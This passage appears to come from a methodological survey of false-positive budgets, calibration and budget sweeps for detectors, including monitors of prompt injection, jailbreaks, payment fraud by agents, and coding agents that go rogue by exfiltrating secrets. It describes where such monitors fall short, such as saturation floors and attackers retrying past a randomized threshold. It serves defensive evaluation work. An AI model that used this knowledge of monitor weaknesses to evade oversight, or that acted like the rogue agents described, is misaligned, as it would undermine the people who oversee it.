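| Budget | Controls per false alarm allowed | Controls needed if none raises an alarm | Controls needed if six raise alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 | about 230 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | about 1,180 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 11,800 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | about 118,000 |

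The last column is the more realistic guide because few detectors have a false-positive rate of zero. Six alarms among the number of controls listed there is a measured rate of about half the budget. With 10,000 controls, a test could confirm a 0.1% budget if no more than four of them raised an alarm, but it could not confirm a 0.01% budget even if none did.

Repeated controls make a sample look larger than it is. The 758 reasoning texts in Srivastava and Paul's benchmark contain only 51 different strings. If a harmless set of the same size had as many repeats and produced no alarms, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the false-positive rate of 0.4% when counting all 758 texts, but 5.9% when counting only the 51 distinct ones. Blakely warns of a similar loss with detectors that score a window of sensor readings at a time. One of these produced about a twentieth as many scores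 as a detector that scores each reading, so its rates are based on fewer independent measurements.

### Measuring a rate and setting a threshold

The limits above apply once the threshold is fixed. Setting the threshold introduces another error, because the 99th percentile of a few hundred calibration scores only estimates the 99th percentile of all harmless traffic. Adding test controls gives a more precise measurement of the resulting false-positive rate, but only a larger calibration set makes the threshold more reliable.

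*MEMSAD* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious text planted in an AI agent's memory, puts the two errors into one formula. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate at the ideal threshold, $n$ the number of test controls and $N$ the number of calibration controls. The probability that the measured rate differs from $f$ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\epsilon^2/2}{f(1-f)+\epsilon/3}\right) + 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\epsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

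The test set appears only in the left-hand term and the calibration set only in the right-hand one. In the paper's example, with 1,000 test controls, 200 calibration controls, $f = 0$ and a tolerance of one percentage point, the test term is less than one in a million and the calibration term is almost 2. (The paper prints 0.45 and 1.6, which do not follow from its formula.) Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about the threshold. The formula is useful for separating the two errors but much too loose for planning a study, because bringing the calibration term below 5% would take about 295,000 calibration controls.

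At a 1% budget, calibrating on about 1,000 prompts, as Tehabsim and colleagues did for MTK, gives the true false-positive rate a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. Testing on 500 prompts adds measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, which brings the combined standard deviation to about 0.54 points. MTK's realized rate of 1.4% on Llama-2 is 0.4 points above the budget, within one standard deviation, so it is no sign that anything went wrong.

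### The rank rule

A common way to set the threshold is to sort the $n$ calibration scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the budget and the brackets mean rounding up. Tavakkoli and colleagues used 299 harmless traffic streams and a budget of 1%, so $k = 300 \times 0.99 = 297$, and the threshold was the third-highest calibration score. If the streams are exchangeable and no scores tie, the chance that a new harmless stream raises a false alarm is then 3/300, or exactly 1%.

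Rounding can leave part of the budget unused. With 150 controls and a 1% budget, $k$ rounds up from 149.49 to 150, so the threshold is the highest score and the expected false-positive rate is 1/151, or 0.66%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the unused part is always less than $1/(n+1)$ and is zero when $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number. With fewer than 99 controls, $k$ is larger than $n$ at a 1% budget, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold.

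That 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. The false-positive rate of the threshold in use remains unknown. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether a model has memorized a text.

If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. When no rounding is needed, its variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows. For 299 controls and $k = 297$, the standard deviation is 0.57 percentage points. In that case, 95% of calibration sets produce a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.4%, and about 42% produce a rate above 1%.

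In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 harmless examples. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless examples. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate of 5% or less. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the false-positive rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

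Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold. For a threshold at position $k$, the probability that the true rate exceeds the budget is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}.$$

Tong and colleagues pick the smallest $k$ for which this sum is at most a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. With 500 controls and a 5% budget, 16 controls score above the resulting threshold instead of 25.

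For the 299 traffic streams, the stricter rule would move the threshold from the third-highest score to the highest. The chance of exceeding 1% would fall from 42% to $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. The expected false-positive rate would also fall, to 0.33%, so on average two thirds of the budget would go unused. With 298 streams, even the highest score would not be strict enough, which is why 299 also appears in the table of sample sizes. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) derives the same minimum for classifiers that may decline to decide, and shows that it applies even when the scores separate the two classes perfectly.

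*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, but strict budgets are an exception. With 1,000 controls and a 1% budget, the rank rule gives a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. At a 0.1% budget, the threshold is the highest control score, and the corresponding range is about 0.003% to 0.37%.

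The rule's guarantee also holds only for traffic like the calibration set, counted in the same unit. In SwarmReconGuard, each stream's score is the highest score of any window within it, so a longer stream has more chances to raise an alarm. Tavakkoli and colleagues therefore claim a 1% rate only per complete stream of comparable length, not for a service that runs continuously.

### Three ways to read a staircase

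With 500 controls and no ties, each step of the ROC curve is 0.2 percentage points wide. Ties make the steps wider because no threshold can separate two items with the same score.

Suppose a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10, and an evaluator tests it on 1,000 controls and 200 attacks.

| Scores flagged | Controls flagged | FPR | Attacks flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% | 50 | 25% |
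| 9 and 10 | 44 | 4.4% | 140 | 70% |

No threshold gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. The evaluator can use the threshold with the highest false-positive rate within the budget, as Blakely does, which gives a detection rate of 25%. Plotting software usually draws a straight line between the points for neighboring thresholds, and that line gives a detection rate of about 32% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The evaluator can also break ties at random. If the monitor flags every item that scores 10 and a random 15% of those that score 9, its expected false-positive rate is 1% and its expected detection rate is about 32%.

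The straight line and the random tie-breaking give the same number, but that number describes a real system only if the deployer randomizes. Few deployers would want to, because the monitor would block a request from one user and pass an identical request from another. An attacker whose prompt scored 9 would also get through 85% of the time and could try again after a failure. Adding a little random noise to the scores, a common way to remove ties, amounts to the same procedure.

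Blakely objects to the straight line because it describes a detector that no threshold produces, and because the steps are widest where a strict budget falls. At a budget of 4.3%, the invented monitor's detection rate is 25% if read at the last corner and 69% if read from the line. Straight segments are harmless in the AUROC because it does not describe any single threshold.

Reading the last corner at a 1% budget gives the monitor a realized false-positive rate of only 0.4%, so a rival with finer scores may look better partly because it can use the whole budget. Readers can notice this only if the realized rate appears beside the detection rate.

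Collecting more harmless readings does not help if a detector gives many of them the same score. PCMCI+, one of Blakely's detectors of tampering with industrial sensors, looks for causal links between sensors. It gave only about 11 distinct scores to about 11,503 harmless readings. That many readings would ordinarily allow the false-positive rate to be adjusted in steps of less than 0.01 percentage points, but 11 scores allow only about 11 different rates, and essentially one of those was usable at a strict budget. The detector's place in a ranking would have depended mainly on where its few available rates happened to fall.

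Blakely therefore left PCMCI+ out of the rankings at fixed budgets but kept it in the AUROC ranking. The study compared how the detectors ranked on a real plant and on a simulator, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. At a 0.1% budget the correlation was 0.65 without PCMCI+ and 0.73 with it, and at 5% it was 0.34 without and 0.49 with. Excluding PCMCI+ lowered the correlation, so it can't have produced the paper's finding that the rankings partly carry over.

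### When too many controls share the top score

Ties restrict the available budgets most when they occur at the top of the scale. If 12% of controls receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 12% of controls. The only way to meet a smaller budget is to flag nothing. Pramod and colleagues call the share of controls with the highest possible score the saturation floor.

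When the monitors use locally run models, each 1-to-10 score is the mean of five samples. Averaging breaks many ties, but it can't separate records whose five samples are all 10. A long harmless record also has many chances to reach 10, because a single message is enough to give the whole record that score.

On prompt injection, two of the monitors had no operating point within the 10% budget because their lowest achievable false-positive rates were 63% and 86%. Pramod and colleagues report these minimums instead of detection rates. Neither monitor ranked the records much better than chance (AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.51), so a finer scale alone would not have made them useful. Asking the monitor with the 86% minimum to reason step by step gave it an operating point within the budget, but it then caught only 22% of attacks.

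A monitor can also rank attacks above controls well and still have a high false-positive floor. Suppose it gives the top score to 90% of attacks and 12% of controls, and the same lower score to everything else. Its AUROC is 0.89, but no threshold that catches any attacks stays within a 10% budget.

Pramod and colleagues found a false-positive floor of about 25% in a monitor that divides the work between two roles, one that reads untrusted content and one that gives the verdict. They attribute most of it to the influence of the reader's summary on the verdict. A larger control set would have allowed a more accurate estimate of the floor but would not have lowered it. Lowering it requires changing the scoring, for example by changing what the second role sees.

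An evaluator whose detector has a floor above the budget can also choose to exceed the budget, as Srivastava and Paul did in Agentic Commerce Bench. Their fraud detectors give each payment session one combined risk score, with a lower threshold for review and a higher one for blocking. They fitted the thresholds on harmless training traffic, with budgets of 10% for review and 1% for blocking, and repeated the experiment three times with new agents and new traffic.

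| Experiment | Sent to review (budget 10%) | Blocked (budget 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 1.5% |

The block rate exceeded its 1% budget in two of the three experiments. The risk scores take few values, and enough harmless sessions share the highest score that a threshold strictly within the budget would have to be above every score, so it would block nothing. Srivastava and Paul preferred a blocking rule that sometimes exceeds the budget to one that never blocks, and they report the rates it reached. They did not let the review rate exceed its budget, because staying under it only means losing some detections.

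Chance could explain part of the overshoot. The first experiment had 1,821 harmless test sessions. If the second had about as many, its 1.9% false-positive rate would represent about 35 sessions, with a confidence interval of about 1.3% to 2.7%, entirely above the 1% budget. The interval for the 1.5% rate would just reach 1%.

When Srivastava and Paul refitted the pipeline to review budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, it caught 26%, 44%, 44% and 69% of attacks. The coarse scores may also explain why doubling the budget from 5% to 10% didn't improve detection, since there may have been no usable threshold between the two.

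### Systems that answer only yes or no

A system that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, so it has only one operating point, with whatever false-positive rate the evaluator measures there. The evaluator can't measure its detection rate at a 1% budget unless that false-positive rate is 1%.

Srivastava and Paul compared four such judges of an agent's reasoning and describe each result as a point, combining a detection rate and a false-positive rate, rather than as a single score. A keyword list and a published security scanner flagged nothing, harmless or fraudulent. Their own pattern-based judge caught an average of 20% across four kinds of attack, with no false positives. A language model acting as judge caught 26%, with a false-positive rate of 13.3%. They conclude that neither of the last two is preferable until someone decides how much weight to give missed attacks and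 false positives.

Random flagging makes it possible to compare the pattern judge and the language model without weighing false alarms against missed attacks. If the pattern judge also flagged a random 13.3% of what it now passes, it would have the language model's false-positive rate and catch about 31% of attacks (20% plus 13.3% of the remaining 80%). The language model catches fewer, so on these averages it does worse than the pattern judge with random flags added. The pattern judge's false-positive rate of zero is uncertain, but even if the true rate were 3.8%, the combination would catch about 28% of attacks at the same total false-positive rate. With only 26 to 46 attacks of each kind, this comparison gives reason to doubt the language model's advantage but doesn't prove that it has none. The two judges also respond to different things, and a system that used both might do better than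 either.

Evaluators can set other detectors' thresholds to match the fixed false-positive rate of a yes-or-no system, as Mishra and colleagues did when they matched monitors to a model's refusals. The comparison is fair, but the budget has to be that fixed rate, which may be far from the one a deployer wants.

A binary verdict can sometimes be replaced with a score. Pramod and colleagues scored the safety classifiers Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which answer "safe" or "unsafe", by the probability each model assigns to "unsafe". This gives a nearly continuous scale and a full ROC curve, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. Asking a judge the same question several times and counting the positive answers also produces a score, but a coarse one. Five repetitions give only six possible values, and harmless items that receive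 five positive answers form their own saturation floor.

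## How a budget is chosen, and what a single budget leaves out

A false-positive budget may still be wrong for the people who handle the alarms, even if the sample is large enough to test it and the detector can meet it. They care about how many alarms arrive each day and how many of those are real, and they can't work out either number from a percentage alone.

One way to choose a budget is to work backwards from the number of false alarms that someone can handle:

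$$\text{budget} = \frac{\text{false alarms tolerated per day}}{\text{harmless items scored per day}}.$$

Blakely converts false-positive budgets into daily false alarms for detectors of tampering with industrial sensors. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a budget of 0.1% allows about three false alarms a day, and 1% allows about 29. Blakely reports results mainly at 0.1% and leaves each site to decide how many alarms to tolerate in its control room.

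The same percentage can produce very different workloads. The simulator in Blakely's study produced a reading every second, and Blakely thinned these to one every 30 seconds to match the plant. A 0.1% budget would allow about 86 false alarms a day at the original rate. One of the neural detectors produces only one score for every 20 or so thinned readings, so the same budget allows it about one false alarm a week. Alarms may also come in bursts, because neighbouring readings tend to be similar. An operator might experience three false alarms in a row as one interruption.

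If a chatbot's users send a million harmless prompts a day and staff can check 200 false alarms a day, the false-positive budget is 0.02%. Confirming that a detector meets this budget would take about 15,000 controls, even if none raised an alarm. An evaluator with 500 controls can't test it, and a result at a 1% budget would apply to a service with 10,000 false alarms a day. The operator would need a larger test or a way to respond to alarms that takes less staff time, such as a second automated check.

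### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common attacks are. If $\pi$ is the share of all items that are attacks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, apply this formula to monitors of coding agents. Their benchmark contains runs in which an agent completes its task faithfully and runs in which it goes rogue partway through, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. One monitor asks the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step. It flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, its precision is

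$$\frac{0.081 \times 0.954}{0.081 \times 0.954 + 0.919 \times 0.056} \approx 0.60.$$

About three in five alarms would be real. But if only 0.1% of runs were rogue, the same monitor's precision would be 1.7%. Out of 100,000 runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 rogue ones and flag about 5,600 of the 99,900 clean ones, so reviewers would have to check about 60 alarms for each rogue run they found.

Half of all alarms are real when the false-positive rate equals the detection rate multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate therefore has to be about as small as the share of attacks. To get back to 60% precision when 0.1% of runs are rogue, the monitor would need to cut its false-positive rate almost ninetyfold, to about 0.06%, without losing any detections.

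The 60% figure is uncertain. Felicia and colleagues set the share of rogue runs at 8.1% when they built their test corpus, and the share in a real deployment could be much lower. The false-positive rate comes from six alarms among 108 clean runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 12%. Precision falls from about 80% to 42% across that interval if the other two numbers stay the same.

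Precision also depends on the clean runs used in the test. On a larger set of 639 rogue runs and 639 clean ones, the same monitor flagged 62% of the rogue runs and 36.4% of the clean ones, which would give a precision of 13% at the 8.1% attack rate. Felicia and colleagues attribute the higher false-positive rate to that set's clean runs, which came from the same templates they had used to develop detection patterns and were unusually hard for this monitor. A precision forecast becomes less reliable as the test's clean runs differ more from those in deployment.

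A stricter monitor can be worth having even if it misses more. As the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 88% of rogue runs and only one of the 108 clean ones. Its precision would be about 89% if 8.1% of runs were rogue and about 9% if 0.1% were. Whether the extra precision justifies missing another 7% of rogue runs depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed run does. The evidence for the extra precision is also weak, since the two judges' false alarms differ by only five runs.

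At the other extreme, a monitor with 847 text-matching rules flagged 86.1% of rogue runs but also 77.8% of clean ones. At the 8.1% attack rate, its precision is 8.9%, so a reviewer who opens one of its alarms is hardly more likely to find a rogue run than one who opens a run at random.

### What the budget is counted per

Felicia and colleagues count false positives per run, although their monitors judge one step at a time. If a detector checks $m$ steps in a run and false alarms occur independently with probability $\alpha$ at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm is

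$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

If false alarms are independent across steps, a false-positive rate of 1% per step flags about 18% of harmless runs with 20 steps. Keeping the rate for whole runs at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per step. Runs in the StepShield benchmark average 12.7 steps, so on the same assumption, a rate of 5.6% per run would correspond to about 0.45% per step.

False alarms at different steps of a real run are unlikely to be independent, because one unusual feature can trigger the detector at several steps. With a 1% false-positive rate at each of 20 steps, the share of harmless runs flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if the alarms always occurred in the same runs, to 20%, if no run had more than one. An evaluator who wants the rate per run has to measure it on complete runs.

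Counting by run can also turn a false alarm into a detection. In StepShield, a rogue run counts as detected even if the first alarm comes before the agent's violation. More than three quarters of the rule-based monitor's detections came before the violation, and 23% came between the violation and three steps after it. The monitor therefore raised a timely alarm in about 20% of rogue runs, compared with its recall of 86.1%. For the GPT-4.1-mini monitor, the corresponding share is about 85%.

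Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the budget for a whole sequence. Their monitor checks a language model's output while the model is producing it. At each step, another model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A higher threshold therefore produces more alarms. If the estimate for a safe sequence falls below the threshold at any step, the sequence counts as one false positive.

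To set the threshold, they use a method called conformal risk control, which gives the CRC monitor its name. It chooses the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of safe calibration sequences, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of them that the monitor flags, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. If the monitor flags $k$ sequences, the condition becomes $(k+1)/(n+1) \leq \varepsilon$, which is the rank rule applied to the lowest safety score in each sequence.

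Like the rank rule, this method guarantees only that the false-positive rate stays within budget on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that limits the chance of exceeding the budget, as Tong and colleagues' rule does, but this version catches less.

One experiment tested budgets from 5% to 50% on step-by-step maths solutions from the model Mistral-7B. The CRC monitor's false-positive rate stayed within the budget on average. At a budget of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of incorrect solutions when the scores came from a model trained to grade reasoning steps, but only about half when they came from Mistral's confidence in its words. Few services would accept interrupting three in ten correct answers, so the experiment is better evidence that the calibration works than that the monitor would be useful at a budget of 1%.

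A budget for the whole sequence also doesn't fix how early the alarm comes. On the maths problems, more complex monitors with the same nominal budget caught more incorrect solutions than the CRC monitor, but much later. The CRC monitor typically raised its alarm about halfway through. An operator might prefer the earlier alarm to a slightly higher detection rate when users would read harmful output as it appears.

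### Several signals, one alarm

False alarms add up when several detectors check one item, just as they do when a detector checks many steps. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines three signals to detect jailbreaks. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response and fills in the words over many steps. One signal compares the model's initial preferences for refusal words and compliance words. The other two measure how quickly its predictions change as it fills in the response.

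Each of the three signals had a threshold set to flag 5% of 450 harmless prompts. Flagging a prompt whenever any signal crossed its threshold produced a combined false-positive rate of about 14%. Three independent signals would give $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%, so overlap between the signals' false alarms barely lowered the combined rate.

Giving each signal a third of the 5% budget brought the combined false-positive rate down to 5.1% but reduced detection. On the model Dream-7B, the looser rule caught at least 78% of every type of attack tested. After the split, the detector caught 56% of DIJA attacks, which mix harmful text with blanks for the model to fill in. The looser rule's detection rates came with a 14% false-positive rate, so it would be wrong to report them as results "at 5%".

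Splitting a false-positive budget across signals can leave some of it unused, because the signals sometimes flag the same harmless prompts. With a target of 10%, the actual false-positive rates were about 9%. Bach and colleagues then put the three signals on a common scale and set one threshold on the largest. This raised the actual rate to 10.0%, but detection improved by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any of the four comparisons they report.

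They blame the splitting rule for much of the gap between the signals' high AUROCs and their low detection rates at the threshold. The small improvement suggests that the unused budget was only a minor cause. Treating three unequal signals alike probably reduced detection more, since a weighted combination trained on labelled attacks raised detection of DIJA on LLaDA-8B from 21% to 54% at the same 10% budget. However, the weighted combination lowered detection of PAD, another template attack, on Dream-7B from 91% to 78%.

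Srivastava and Paul faced a larger version of the problem in their payment fraud benchmark. Seven detectors, each with a 10% budget, would together have sent 47% of harmless sessions to review. They therefore set the budget on the pipeline's combined risk score, which determines whether anyone reviews the session.

### What a larger budget buys

The table combines the detection rates that Srivastava and Paul measured for their fraud pipeline with an invented workload of 100 fraudulent sessions for every 10,000 harmless ones. It assumes that the pipeline flags as many harmless sessions as each budget allows.

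| Review budget | Attacks caught | Extra false alarms | Extra frauds caught | False alarms per extra fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 100 | 26 | 4 |
| 5% | 44% | 400 | 18 | 22 |
| 10% | 44% | 500 | 0 | none caught |
| 20% | 69% | 1,000 | 25 | 40 |

Each row shows the change from the row above, and the first row shows the change from no detector. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% catches no more frauds, while raising it to 20% catches another quarter of them. If frauds were ten times rarer, each fraud caught would come with ten times as many false alarms. The pipeline didn't use the whole 10% budget, so some of the extra false alarms in the table would not occur.

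The overall detection rate also doesn't show which kinds of fraud the pipeline misses at a given budget. At the 10% budget, the pipeline detected eight of the twenty kinds no better than chance, including overcharging by a genuine seller. Honest prices also vary, so the 10% budget set the alarm threshold at 1.45 times the quoted price, and the pipeline caught 3% of overcharges. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

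The cost of reviews can rule out a false-positive budget that looks modest. In one paper's production data, the median payment was \$0.007. At an assumed price of \$1, a human review costs 143 times that much. The paper's estimated cost of running the detectors on its test traffic was \$138, including \$123 for reviews, to protect \$18 of payments. Its breakdown by review price gives a slightly different total for the same \$1 review.

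| Cost per review | Total cost | Cost as a multiple of payments protected |
|---|---|---|
| \$0.10 | \$23.74 | 1.3 |
| \$0.25 | \$41.50 | 2.3 |
| \$1.00 | \$130.27 | 7.2 |
| \$5.00 | \$603.73 | 33.3 |

Each dollar added to the price of a review raises the total by about \$118. That matches the number of harmless sessions the pipeline flagged (6.5% of 1,821), so the review costs in this table come from false alarms. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 18 false alarms, and reviewing them at \$1 each would cost as much as all the payments the reviews were meant to protect.

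When payments are larger, the total cost can fall below the value of the payments protected. With \$1 reviews and the same false-positive and detection rates, it falls to 1.2 times that value at a median payment of \$0.05, and to 0.30 times at \$0.50. For very small payments, Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person should review an agent once enough evidence has accumulated against it, instead of reviewing each flagged payment. The budget would then have to limit the share of harmless agents sent for review, and the benchmark's per-session rates would not show whether the detectors met it.

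### When one budget is enough

Many evaluations report a single budget, for sensible reasons. A detection rate at a 1% false-positive budget can be compared with rates at the same budget in earlier papers. A team with a fixed number of reviewers runs one threshold at a time and mainly needs to know how much it detects at that threshold. An evaluator who commits to a budget in advance also can't wait for the results and then choose the budget that favours a preferred detector.

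That last protection disappears if the evaluator chose the budget after seeing the results. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, the linear probe beat MTK at a 1% budget and lost to it at 5%. An evaluator could headline either result, and a reader who saw only one would not know about the other. Blakely chose the budget, and decided to report at it, before seeing any results. The study also sets no pass mark for detection, because Blakely could have chosen one only after seeing the results.

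Choosing budgets in advance protects against selecting whichever one gives a favourable result. An evaluator who names four budgets in advance and reports all four has no more room to do this than one who names a single budget.

Reusing a budget from earlier work makes results less comparable than it may seem, because two papers can both use 1% and still differ in their controls, in what they count as one item, and in how many signals share the budget. Even when those match, the budget may not suit a new workload. A 0.1% budget that produces three false alarms a day at Blakely's plant would produce 1,000 a day on a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily.

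*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows a convention failing in a new setting. The population stability index measures how far a batch of data has shifted from a reference set, and a common industry rule is to raise an alarm at 0.2. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. The detector raised an alarm on an average of 29 of the 30 days with 100 records a day, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300. The rule fixes a score rather than a false-positive rate, but the example shows that the alarm load can change while a familiar threshold stays the same. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. Reporting the conventional budget keeps results comparable with earlier work, and the evaluator can add the budget that the workload requires.

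Fixed review capacity is the best reason to concentrate on one budget. Even then, the team would want to know whether detection changes sharply near that budget. In Xing and Brian's simulation of peer review, naive colluders were hard to detect at a 5% budget and much easier at 10%, so an organizer who saw only the 5% result would have no reason to ask for more reviewing time. In the fraud pipeline, a 5% budget catches just as much as a 10% budget, but an operator who saw only the 10% result would not know this. Capacity can also change after the evaluation. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the false-positive rate they can handle halves.

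A single false-positive budget cannot suit every reader of a published benchmark, because readers differ in how many false positives they can tolerate. In Srivastava and Paul's calculation, a false-positive rate that makes review far too expensive for payments of less than a cent is affordable for payments of \$500, where the total cost is 0.21 times the payments protected. Similarly, a control room with one operator and a company with a large review team may reasonably choose different detectors from the same set of scores.

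A single declared budget is enough when the evaluation supports one decision by one operator whose workload and review capacity are known. The evaluator should declare it before seeing the attack results, count false positives in the unit that reviewers will handle, and use controls that resemble the operator's harmless traffic. The evaluator should also calculate results at nearby budgets, such as half and twice the declared one, to check that the detection rates and the ranking of the detectors stay much the same. A pass-or-fail test against a contractual false-positive limit is simpler, because the limit is already settled and results at looser budgets can't change whether the detector meets it.

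## How to run and report a budget sweep

A budget sweep repeats one evaluation at several false-positive budgets. Each detector scores every item once, and the evaluator calculates the results at each budget from those scores, so extra budgets add almost no computation. It is harder to choose the budgets before seeing the results and to judge which differences between detectors are larger than chance would produce.

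### The procedure

1. Name the controls and split them. State where the harmless examples come from and what counts as one item. Keep the calibration set apart from the fresh controls that will measure the realized rate, and keep both apart from the detectors' training data. Put all items from one conversation or template into the same set.
2. Write down one primary budget and a grid of others before running any detector on the attacks. The primary budget comes from the expected workload, and the grid should extend to either side of it. Blakely, for example, used 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.
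3. Drop the budgets that the sample cannot resolve. A reasonable minimum is ten expected false alarms in both the calibration set and the fresh controls, so 1,000 controls in each support a 1% budget but not a 0.1% budget. If a detector's tied scores leave it no threshold within a budget, report its lowest attainable false-positive rate instead.
4. Set every detector's threshold for every budget on the calibration set, using the same rule for all of them, and then freeze the thresholds.
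5. Run the detectors on the fresh controls. Report the number of false alarms as well as the realized rate and its interval.
6. Run the detectors on the attacks. Report the detection rate for each attack family at each budget, with an interval and the number of attacks.
7. Plot the ROC curves with a logarithmic false-positive axis.
8. Release the scores.

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure for a detector of manipulated product listings and web pages. Some shops and search engines use a language model to rank items, and a seller can add persuasive text that moves an item to the top. The researchers chose their thresholds on 288 attacks and 1,437 honest texts, with a target false-positive rate of at most 1%. On 5,754 new honest texts, the actual rate was 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.6%. A looser setting had a 5% target but an actual rate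 of only 2.5%, so it produced about twice as many false alarms as the stricter setting, rather than the five times as many that the targets suggested.

They compute their intervals by resampling whole search queries, each with about ten competing texts, because texts that answer the same query are not independent. They also disclose that they changed the detector once after seeing test results. They removed a component that lowered detection, chose the threshold again on the validation data, and reported both versions. Such a change is acceptable even with a plan made in advance, as long as readers are told about it.

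The breakdown by source also matters. At the stricter setting, the detector caught 89.6% of the attacks that append a chain of reasoning to a listing overall, but its detection rate was 97.5% on Amazon products and only 50.0% on web pages, which supplied a sixth of the test queries.

The confidence interval for an attack family with few prompts can be very wide. In the jailbreak comparison by Tehabsim and colleagues, one family of persuasive rewrites had only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2 at the 5% budget, a rate of 74% with an exact 95% confidence interval of 49% to 91%. Tehabsim and colleagues also caution that such intervals cover only the families in the test. The intervals don't indicate how a detector would do against a new kind of jailbreak.

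The logarithmic axis in step 7 makes strict budgets visible. Budgets up to 1% take up only a hundredth of an ordinary axis from 0% to 100%, while the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up a third of a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the curve begins at the false-positive rate equivalent to one false alarm. Shading the region with fewer than ten false alarms warns readers not to compare curves there.

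Carlini and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for the true-positive rate as well. That suits privacy attacks, where identifying even 0.1% of members matters. For safety detectors, a linear vertical axis is usually better, because a logarithmic one puts detection rates of 90% and 99% very close together.

Releasing the scores lets other people check the work and calculate results at any budget they need. Tehabsim and colleagues confirmed that they were running MTK correctly by reproducing the score for each prompt in its public release. The release did not include the procedure for setting the threshold, so they could not reconstruct the developers' operating point exactly. Besides the scores, a score file needs only each item's number, label, source and attack family, so evaluators can publish it even when the attack prompts are too dangerous to share.

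### What the interval should cover

An interval for a detection rate can be calculated at a fixed threshold or at a fixed false-positive rate. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) illustrate both in *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, with 141 patients who had suffered a brain haemorrhage. A clinical scale predicted which patients would do poorly. The 95% interval for the true-positive rate was 26% to 54% at one threshold on the scale, and 33% to 69% at a false-positive rate of 10%. The first interval describes a rule that a hospital could adopt, while the second also includes the uncertainty about which threshold produces a 10% false-positive rate.

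Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, derive how the two sources of error combine. They study randomized experiments, where the curve shows what share of treated people exceed each upper quantile of the untreated group, but the algebra has the same form. In the terms used here, the error in a detection rate at budget $\alpha$ is approximately

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}(\alpha) - \text{TPR}(\alpha) \approx e_{\text{attack}} - r(\alpha)\, e_{\text{benign}}.$$

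Here $e_{\text{attack}}$ is the sampling error in the share of attacks above the ideal threshold, $e_{\text{benign}}$ is the same error for the controls, and $r(\alpha)$ is the slope of the ROC curve at budget $\alpha$. In the two-normal model, detector A's ROC curve has a slope of about 17 at a 1% budget. If chance in the calibration set produces a threshold with an actual false-positive rate of 1.3% instead of 1%, the detection rate rises by about five points.

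An evaluator who treats the thresholds as exact leaves out the second term, which can make a comparison look much more certain than it is. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 calibration controls and 500 attacks, and their scores are independent given whether an item is an attack. At a 1% budget, the 95% interval for the difference in their detection rates is about ±6 points without the error in the thresholds and ±14 points with it.

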